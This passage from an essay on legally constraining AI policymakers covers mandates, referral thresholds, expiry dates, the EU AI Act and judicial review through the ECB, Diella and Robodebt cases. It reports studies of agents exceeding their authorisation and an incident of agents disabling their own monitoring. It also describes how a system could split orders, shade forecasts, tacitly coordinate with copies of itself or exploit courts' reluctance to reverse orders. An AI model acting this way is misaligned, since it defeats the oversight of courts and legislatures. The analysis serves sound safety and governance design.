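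The system could respect those words and still control rents, for example by offering grants to landlords near hospitals only for flats let below a certain price. The EU Court dealt with a similar manoeuvre when it extended the ban on buying bonds from governments to purchases with an equivalent effect. Drafters could include a similar extension in the mandate from the start. The judge would then have to look at effects, but only in one area, and could get evidence from the housing ministry instead of the hospital system.

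Reserving an area also rules out some measures that would work. If using vacant flats is the quickest way to free hospital beds, the system can only request them, and the ministry can refuse.

### A duty to stop and ask

Each agreement for a prescribing system in Utah defines when the system must hand a case to a person, such as when there are signs that a condition is getting worse or a mismatch in the patient's records. The AI office writes the agreements so that a company gains nothing by handing over fewer cases. Patients can ask for a human at any point without giving a reason.

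A mandate could require an AI policymaker to refer any decision whose predicted side effects pass a threshold. The threshold could apply to a score from an impact measure, but a single figure for one area would be easier to check. For example, the hospital system might have to send the housing minister any order that it expects to raise a city's rents by more than 1 percent. In a dispute, the judge would check the forecast in the log and whether the system had stopped to refer the order.

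The system could avoid the duty by splitting its plans. Ten orders that each raise rents by 0.4 percent raise them by about 4 percent together, and the minister would see none of them. Adding up the forecasts over a year prevents this. It is harder to prevent forecasts that are chosen to stay below the limit. If the system expects an order to raise rents by 0.8 percent, but thinks anything from 0.2 to 1.9 percent is plausible, a rule based on the best guess lets it proceed. A rule based on the top of the range would not, and is safer because it gives the system a reason to reduce its uncertainty before acting. An independent office should also compare old forecasts with what later happened to rents, and look closely at any system whose forecasts cluster just below the limit.

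Experiments with AI agents suggest that a simpler mandate, which tells the system to ask whenever it is unsure of its authority, may not work well. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had done more than its user authorised. In one case, a user who wanted help with a programming error let the agent consult a forum, and the agent posted the user's private code there. Every task could be finished without overstepping, but the researchers left the unauthorised action technically possible. The four models tested overstepped in 19.2 percent of 6,864 attempts.

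More reasoning made no overall difference. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led agents astray 23.5 percent of the time, and planted malicious instructions did so 17.6 percent of the time. Agents overstepped in 14.0 percent of the attempts in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6 percent of the others. This is only a correlation, since the tasks that prompt a question may differ from the rest. One model asked in 8.3 percent of its attempts and another in 45.6 percent, so a mandate that let the system decide when to ask would work very differently depending on which model the government bought.

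*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that each included a tempting but unauthorised shortcut. The models that completed more than 90 percent of the tasks exceeded their authorisation in 43 to 61 percent of runs, mostly by looking at data they did not need. Yet for 86 percent of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without doing so. The tasks were designed to include these shortcuts, so the rates do not apply to everyday use.

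The two studies disagree about whether more capable models overstep more. Cao and colleagues found that they do, while Zhang and colleagues found no relation between finishing tasks and overstepping, though all their models finished most of the tasks. Neither study found that more capable models overstepped less. Agents have also overstepped in real work. OpenAI disclosed two incidents in October 2026 in which its agents read routine instructions as giving wider permission than anyone had intended, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

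Phrases such as "and other necessary measures" are therefore risky in an AI's mandate. The CDC's lawyers relied on similar words to defend the eviction ban, and an AI policymaker might rely on them many times a day.

A referral threshold can also be too low. A minister who receives five orders a week can study them, but one who receives 300 will probably start approving them unread, in which case the delay achieves very little.

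### Expiry dates

Utah's agreements last at most 12 months, with up to two extensions of 12 months each. When one ends, the ordinary rule applies to the company again. A judge needs only the date of the act to enforce such a limit.

An expiry date also takes effect when nobody is willing to use a power to cancel. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every renewal and the AI office could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The refusal was defensible on those facts, but the board could only advise, and the office with the power to cancel had arranged the pilot. An expiry date makes a pilot's supporters argue for continuing it. In Utah, the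 same office also decides on extensions, so a legislature that wanted an independent decision would have to make that decision itself.

An AI policymaker whose powers expired in December could sign 20-year contracts in November, leaving its policies in force for decades. Drafters can forbid commitments that run past the expiry date unless the legislature approves them. They can do less to prevent dependence on the system. Once hospitals relied on it, hardly anyone would vote to let it lapse. To keep that option open, the government would have to keep paying enough trained staff to take over, even if it never needed them.

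Expiry does the most harm where a policy depends on long-term promises, such as a central bank's promise of low inflation. People would not believe such a promise if it rested only on a system that might disappear within a year. Legislators could reduce the harm by writing the inflation goal into permanent law and letting only the system's authority to pursue it expire.

### Separate systems for separate areas

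Each Utah agreement covers one company, one product and one defined set of tasks. A government could similarly put different AI systems in charge of hospitals, housing and transport, and a judge would check which system had issued an order. Someone in each area would also have a reason to object when another area's system intruded on it.

That protection depends on the systems being able to disagree. In the example with three tools, a separate housing regulator was useful because it might refuse to cancel the rise in house prices. Two copies of the same model would probably settle on the same package without communicating, so a judge would find no signs of coordination. The law would have to require the systems to come from different developers, or keep people in charge of one of the areas. Even then, separate systems would spend time reacting to each other and would miss some gains that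 a single system could find by planning across all the areas.

Drafters also have to define what counts as the system. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the model GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5 percent of attempts when it ran in one company's agent software and in 18.9 percent when it ran in another's. If a mandate named only the model, the operator could change the software around it, and possibly the model's behaviour, without anyone's approval.

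### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 separates models from the systems that companies build with them, and ties many of its duties to what a system is for. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name.

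The system normally counts as high-risk if its purpose falls within a listed area, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The provider must then manage the system's risks, make sure it keeps logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. As Blycha and colleagues note, the provider must also assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Anyone who gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

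A general-purpose model, like those behind chatbots, has no single intended purpose, so the Act regulates it by what it can do. Its developer must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. When a company turns a general-purpose model into a system for judging benefit claims, that system has its own purpose, and the high-risk rules apply to it.

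A purpose written down before the dispute began could help a court. But the provider writes it, much as the ECB stated its own objective, and a vendor might call its product a drafting aid when officials accept nearly every decision it drafts. The Act also differs from a mandate, because using a system outside its intended purpose can breach the Act or move duties to someone else, but does not by itself put a public decision beyond the authority's powers.

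An AI ruler would be more like a general-purpose model than a system for benefit claims, and the amount of computing power used to train it would not help a judge decide whether it was allowed to reroute a bus. To get a usable standard from the Act's method, the legislature would have to write a purpose for each area where the ruler would act, which would come close to creating separate systems.

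### When a tight mandate leaves only an adviser

Suppose the hospital system's mandate combines several of these limits. The system may set operating schedules and discharge dates, run its own shuttles and spend up to €50 million a year. It must leave housing and public transport to others, and its powers last three years. It can no longer issue any of its three earlier orders, on flats, buses and damp, but it can still advise the ministers by sending them its forecasts. It keeps control of scheduling decisions, which hospitals make in large numbers every week and which seldom affect housing.

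A program that set interest rates would lose less. It would need only one tool. Central banks seldom move a rate by more than half a percentage point at a time, so the program could refer larger changes to a committee and still make most decisions itself.

Both are useful under a tight mandate because people already know the tools and most of the decisions are routine. The usual case for an AI ruler is that it could find combinations of housing, wage and energy policy that separate ministries miss. A mandate specific enough for a court to apply easily would rule out most of those combinations or send each one to a minister, so the AI could only advise on nearly all the decisions that justified building it.

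Legislators should judge a mandate by how much the AI gets done under it as well as by how few breaches it produces. When Cao and colleagues ran one model in software that separates planning from acting, the share of runs in which it overstepped fell from 61 to 8 percent. But among the runs that stayed within bounds, the share that completed the task fell from 94 to 23 percent. The software was not a legal mandate, so these figures do not measure how many fewer tasks an AI would complete under one, but they show how a system can appear to comply well because it gets little done.

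An AI system that only advises may have as much influence as one that decides. If ministers sign whatever it proposes, its advice can cover housing, wages and energy at once, and each order will be within the powers of the minister who signed it. To find a fault, a judge would have to establish that the minister had not really made the decision, which is much harder than checking whether a drug is on a list. Courts may therefore have less to review if a legislature forbids AI systems to decide anything than if it gives those systems a few powers of their own and requires each use to be logged.

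## Whether a case reaches court in time and what a ruling changes

Judges can hold a public body to its mandate only if someone is entitled to bring a case and the ruling comes while the body's decision still matters. In autumn 2026, one court dismissed a case about an AI system and another dismissed a case about the ECB, and neither decided whether anyone had exceeded a mandate.

### Two cases that stopped short of the mandate

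In September 2025 Albania's president signed decrees appointing the prime minister and cabinet and making the prime minister responsible for Diella, an AI system the government presented as a minister. Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to annul the passages about Diella, arguing that the president had invented a kind of ministry the constitution does not provide for. The court took up the case in May 2026 and rejected it by a majority on 8 October, according to Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), which printed the court's announcement.

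The lawmakers had three routes under the constitution, and all failed. The court can review general rules, but these passages affected only the prime minister. It can settle disputes between branches of government, but the lawmakers were not a party to such a dispute and had suffered no direct harm from one. It can also check whether an office-holder is eligible, but the judges did not think Diella held an office. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reported that their full reasons, published on 9 November, described Diella as a program without legal capacity that processes data for public tenders. Two judges dissented and would have annulled the passages.

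The court's principle that AI cannot create or transfer public powers would probably help a company that lost a tender more than it helped the lawmakers, because the company would have suffered direct harm from a specific decision. But an official would presumably have signed that decision, so the company would have to show that the official had in fact left the choice to Diella.

The second case concerned PEPP, the bond-buying programme that the ECB set up on 24 March 2020 and later expanded to €1,850 billion. Egidy (2021) notes in *Proportionality and procedure of monetary policy-making* that complaints against it were already pending in Germany by August 2020. The German Constitutional Court published its dismissal on 12 November 2026. By then the ECB had long since stopped adding to its PEPP holdings, and for almost two years it had not replaced bonds that matured.

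The challengers lost because they had not argued their case fully enough, according to the summary published with the order (Federal Constitutional Court, 2026). Anyone who claims that an EU body has exceeded its powers must address the opposing arguments, including the reasoned views of the German government and the Bundestag, the federal parliament. Those views carry considerable weight if the government and the Bundestag have examined the question properly.

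Challengers can reasonably be expected to answer the arguments against them, and elected bodies have a better claim than judges to decide how far Germany should go along with the ECB. But in these cases the challengers were complaining that those bodies had failed to act, so the court gave weight to the views of institutions whose conduct was in question. If a court applied this rule to an AI policymaker, the ministry in charge could ask the system to draft a 400-page opinion on its own powers, and a tenant with one lawyer would have to rebut it.

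### What the 2020 judgment changed

In 2020 the German Constitutional Court told the Bundesbank to stop taking part in the ECB's public sector bond purchases (the PSPP) after three months unless the ECB showed that it had weighed their side effects. The court had no authority to give the ECB orders, so it required the German government and the Bundestag to press the ECB for that assessment.

The authorities took only 58 days to respond to the ruling, according to the chronology in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 29 April 2021* (2021). On 3 and 4 June 2020 the ECB's Governing Council discussed the costs and benefits of its purchases, broadly agreed that the benefits had so far clearly outweighed the side effects, and then decided to keep buying €20 billion of assets a month. On 26 June the finance ministry received ECB documents, some secret, sent them to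 the Bundestag and declared that they met the court's requirements. The ministry later said its letter followed weeks of review, and the court found this plausible. On 2 July a broad majority of the Bundestag agreed with the ministry. Four members objected in written statements, complaining among other things that the documents were in English and partly classified.

The Bundesbank therefore never had to stop buying bonds. More than 1,700 of the people who had won in May asked the court to make the government and the Bundestag prove that they had complied with the ruling, and to let them see the unpublished documents. Another successful challenger wanted the ECB to publish a new assessment and the Bundesbank to stay out of the programme until it did.

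The court refused both requests on 29 April 2021. It explained that an enforcement order can only carry out the original judgment, and everything the challengers now objected to had happened since, so they would have to start a new case. The court would have made an exception if the authorities had done nothing, or so little that it amounted to "complete inaction", but there had been committee hearings, a plenary debate and a vote. The proceedings did not cover whether the ECB's assessment was good enough in every respect.

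The record that the judges had found missing in 2020 now existed, but assessing it would have required another lawsuit. Courts have a good reason not to keep rewriting final judgments. Still, the winners were not allowed to read the documents, so they had to accept parliament's word that these had remedied the violation of their rights.

The judgment arguably caused more trouble for Germany than for the ECB. In June 2021 the European Commission opened an infringement case, the procedure it uses against member states that break EU law, because the German judges had refused to follow the EU Court. It called the judgment "a serious precedent" for courts in other countries, according to DW's *EU launches infringement proceedings against Germany*. A summary of the case by Rocha records that, in the Commission's view, the refusal to enforce the judgment had not repaired the breach. Agence Europe's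 *Karlsruhe Court ruling on ECB ‘quantitative easing’* reported that the Commission closed the case on 2 December 2021, after the German government formally recognised the primacy of EU law. The government also promised to use all the means at its disposal to avoid another such ruling, although it cannot tell its constitutional court how to decide.

### Whether a duty to explain restrains anyone

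Egidy predicted much of this. She argued that the judgment had limited immediate legal consequences, and that requiring the ECB to substantiate its decisions was a poor way to make it more accountable to the public. In 2019, Mark Dawson, Adina Maricut-Akbik and Ana Bobić had argued in *Reconciling Independence and Accountability at the European Central Bank* that courts and parliaments mostly checked the ECB's procedures, which left the substance of its decisions largely unchallenged.

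The events of June 2020 support them, because the ECB held a discussion, recorded it and did not change its purchases. Egidy would rather strengthen the ECB's regular hearings before the European Parliament and require it to publish more, which would at least have helped with the secret documents.

She also expected the judgment to matter more in the long run, because the German judges had suggested that they might review the balance itself in a later case. The obvious opportunity was the challenge to PEPP, which they dismissed without addressing the balance. They have not ruled out such a review, but an ECB official would have less reason to fear it now than in 2020.

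The argument that the duty is a real constraint depends on what the ECB has done since. In its latest strategy overview, the ECB (2025) commits to assessing proportionality systematically in its monetary policy decisions. It compares the intended effects on borrowing conditions and inflation with the unintended effects on the economy and the financial system, and allows for uncertainty about both. The result may change how heavily it uses a measure or how it designs one, and can be a reason to bring inflation back to target more slowly. This is close to what the German judges wanted, and it casts doubt on the objection that a bank whose first duty is price stability has no room to consider anything else.

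The ECB gives two examples of designs that limit side effects. It left household mortgages out of a scheme that offered banks cheap long-term loans, to avoid encouraging a housing boom, and it lends out some of the bonds it holds so that investors don't run short of them. Both are sensible, but they date from 2014 and 2015, before the judgment. They are therefore evidence that the ECB can limit a measure's side effects, but not that a court caused it to do so.

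By 2025 a growing number of ECB policymakers wanted a higher bar for future bond purchases. The bank's vice-president said it had learned more about their side effects, Khaleej Times reported. Experience is a simpler explanation for that change than the duty to assess proportionality, since inflation had surged and central banks had lost money on their bonds. Showing that the duty itself restrains the ECB would require an example of a measure that the bank shrank or dropped because of a proportionality assessment, and no such example appears in the court's order or the ECB's overview.

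A written assessment can still be useful later. The June 2020 account recorded the Governing Council's view of costs and benefits at the time, so a critic can compare that view with what happened afterwards. An auditor could do the same with an AI policymaker's logged forecasts.

### Robodebt

In Australia, a court ruling stopped Robodebt, an automated programme the government had designed to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Robodebt was a simple calculation, not an AI system in today's sense. It began on a small scale in 2015 and ran fully from the middle of 2016.

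Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Robodebt took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26, and treated the average as their income for every fortnight. Suppose someone is unemployed and correctly claims benefits for the first half of the year, then finds a job and earns A$26,000 in the second half. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person seems to have hidden that much income in every fortnight on benefits. Unless people could produce old payslips to disprove this, the government demanded that they repay the benefits.

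The law did not allow the government to establish a debt in this way. A royal commission later found that lawyers in the responsible department had warned of the problem in 2014, before the scheme began. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. His decisions were unpublished and bound the department only in those cases, and it kept sending notices to everyone else. At its peak, the scheme produced about 20,000 notices a week, roughly as many as staff had previously handled in a year.

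Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court early in 2019. The government recalculated the debt as zero, and her case ended without a ruling. Deanna Amato sued next, over a debt of about A$2,750 that the government had partly recovered by seizing her tax refund. The government conceded, and on 27 November 2019 the court declared that the debt had no valid basis.

That declaration covered one person's debt, but all the others had the same flaw. The government had stopped relying on averages alone a few days earlier. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in June 2021, it found that the government had wrongly claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected roughly A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government repaid the money and added A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

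The legal question in Robodebt was easy once it reached a court. The law required evidence of actual fortnightly income and the government had none, so the court didn't have to weigh the scheme's savings against the distress it caused. The scheme lasted because the people it harmed mostly had small debts and no lawyers, and because the department could settle with anyone who threatened to obtain a ruling. An AI policymaker's operator could avoid rulings in the same way by withdrawing each order that someone challenged. Courts could prevent this if the law let them decide the general question even after the operator had withdrawn the claimant's own order.

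| Measure | Start | Ruling | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPP | March 2015 | EU Court, December 2018 | 3 years 9 months | Lawful |
| PSPP | March 2015 | German Constitutional Court, May 2020 | 5 years 2 months | ECB had to show its weighing |
| PEPP | March 2020 | German Constitutional Court, November 2026 | 6 years 8 months | Dismissed, mandate not decided |
| Robodebt, full scheme | Mid-2016 | Federal Court of Australia, November 2019 | Over 3 years | Debt invalid |
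| Diella | September 2025 | Albanian Constitutional Court, October 2026 | 1 year 1 month | Dismissed, powers not decided |

The PSPP cases took so long partly because two courts were involved. The German judges referred their questions to the EU Court in July 2017. The EU Court took about 17 months to answer, and the German judges then took about 17 more to reject the answer. Meanwhile, the ECB bought bonds without a break until December 2018, the month of the EU Court's ruling. Its holdings of public bonds under the programme reached €2,218 billion in 2020 (Dermine, 2020, *The Ruling of the Bundesverfassungsgericht in PSPP*).

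A central bank makes few large decisions, so a ruling after five years can still concern the bank's current policy. An AI policymaker that issued 100 orders a day would issue about 39,000 in the time the Albanian court needed, and about 189,000 between the start of the PSPP and the German judgment. Many of the later orders would depend on earlier ones.

### Stopping a system while judges decide

A court can issue an interim order, which suspends a measure until the judges have decided the case. In March 2021 the German Constitutional Court told Germany's president not to sign the law approving the financing of the EU's €750 billion pandemic recovery fund until it had considered a request for such an order. It rejected the request in April (Federal Constitutional Court, *Unsuccessful application for preliminary injunction against promulgation of the domestic act*, 2021). In December 2022 the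 judges ruled by six votes to one that German participation was lawful, but by then the fund was already operating (The Irish Times, *Top German court dismisses challenges to EU crisis fund*, 2022). If the challengers had won, the judges would have had to deal with money that governments had already received.

In such cases the German judges compare what would happen if they refused the order and the challenge later succeeded with what would happen if they granted it and the challenge later failed. The same comparison would work for an AI policymaker. Suppose the hospital system from the earlier example reserves 200 vacant public flats for patients who are ready to leave hospital, and the housing authority sues. If the judge suspends the reservation for three weeks and it proves lawful, 200 patients will have waited three weeks longer than necessary. If the judge lets it stand and it proves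 unlawful, 200 people will be living in flats from which nobody wants to evict them. A short suspension is the better risk, but one lasting 13 months might not be.

The comparison gets worse for challengers as people come to depend on a system. A judge might have suspended the hospital system's scheduling in its first week without much harm. After three years, with every hospital's rota built around it, the same order could cancel operations across the country. The judge would probably refuse it, however strong the challenger's case. The operator would then have an advantage in court only because it had made itself hard to replace.

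Judges could avoid some of this by suspending one kind of order instead of the whole system. For example, they could stop new reservations of flats and leave discharge dates alone, provided the operator can disable one tool without disrupting the rest. Legislators could require operators to have this ability and to keep a fallback ready, such as the last unchallenged schedule. A judge who knows what will replace the system's decisions can compare the risks much more easily.

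The law also has to determine whether a challenged measure stays in force before a judge has looked at the case. Challenging a measure in the EU Court does not suspend it unless the court orders a suspension. Under German administrative law, an objection to an official order usually suspends it, with some exceptions, including taxes. If Australia had suspended every disputed Robodebt demand until an official had checked the person's real income, the government would have collected far less money it was not owed.

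Automatically suspending an order when someone objects to it suits orders that take something from a particular person, because a delay usually does the public little harm. It would be dangerous for interest rate changes, which any speculator could then block by filing a complaint. Even in the hospital system, someone could block every new order just by objecting to it. The suspension could therefore end after, say, ten days unless a judge extended it, but this would work only if the courts had enough judges to read the objections in time.

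### Undoing decisions that others depend on

Robodebt's debts were separate, so the government could cancel one without affecting the others. It could refund the money using a list of names and amounts, although no refund made up for the distress of people chased for years for money they did not owe.

Bond purchases are harder to reverse because selling a large holding at once would disturb the markets. The German judges allowed for this in 2020. If the ECB had failed to justify the PSPP, the Bundesbank would have had to sell its bonds, but under a "possibly long-term" strategy agreed with the other central banks. The EU Court can likewise annul an act but declare that some of its effects remain valid.

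An AI policymaker might issue many linked orders. Suppose a court finds the reservation of flats unlawful after eight months. By then the hospital system has filled the freed beds, booked surgeons for the extra operations, and cancelled a contract for temporary wards. Annulling the first order would not bring the wards back, and undoing everything that followed would harm patients who had nothing to do with the dispute.

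A saved copy of the system could help a court identify what needs correcting. An expert could rerun the eight months of decisions without the reserved flats and compare the results. If, hypothetically, 4,600 of 5,000 later orders came out the same, the judge could leave those alone and ask the hospitals to review the other 400. A rerun gets less reliable the further it goes, because patients would have arrived and recovered differently too, but it would still be a better starting point than anything a court had for the ECB. The expert would also need to check whether the operators had trained a newer version on the results of the unlawful orders, since that version might keep producing similar ones.

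If judges leave an order's past effects in place whenever reversing them would be disruptive, a body can gain by acting quickly and on a large scale. The ECB had little reason to do this on purpose, but an AI system that predicts how courts behave might learn that judges are least likely to undo its largest orders. A court could reduce that incentive by making the operator pay for the harm even where the effects have to stay.

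### Who has to obey

The Albanian judges described Diella as a program with no legal capacity. A court cannot fine or question such a program, so it must direct its order to someone who can change what the system does. For Robodebt, that was a government department, which could stop using averages with one instruction to staff and programmers. In this respect, a computer system can be easier to correct than a large bureaucracy, because when the operator removes a tool, it is gone from every office at once.

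A court may have no power over the party responsible, just as the German court had none over the ECB. If a ministry rents its AI policymaker from a foreign company and only the company can alter it, the ministry can obey a ruling by switching the system off. But if hospitals can't do without the system, the ministry will probably ask the company for a change and then tell the judge it has done what it could. A German judge applying the 2021 standard would accept that, because writing to the company is more than complete inaction. A legislature could avoid the problem by refusing to give public powers to any system the government cannot modify itself.

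The German rule that later measures need a new case would be particularly awkward for software. An operator that updated its system every fortnight could answer each ruling with a new version and claim that the court had not yet judged it. The challengers would have to start again, and a year later they would be about two dozen versions behind. Judges would need the power to keep a case open after the ruling, have an expert test whether new versions still issue the forbidden kind of order, and return to the case if they do. The German court was not willing to do this much, but testing software for one specified fault is a narrower job than reassessing a whole bond programme.

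Governments can also respond by making the unlawful act lawful. The German court's 2021 order listed this among the proper responses to an ultra vires act. The government and parliament may seek a treaty change that transfers the missing power after the fact, as long as they stay within the constitution's unchangeable core. Parliament must normally hold a public debate before a decision is made on how to put matters right. Changing a treaty with 27 members is slow, but a single national legislature could widen an AI policymaker's mandate in an afternoon. If the system had become indispensable by the time of the ruling, most legislators would probably vote to do so.
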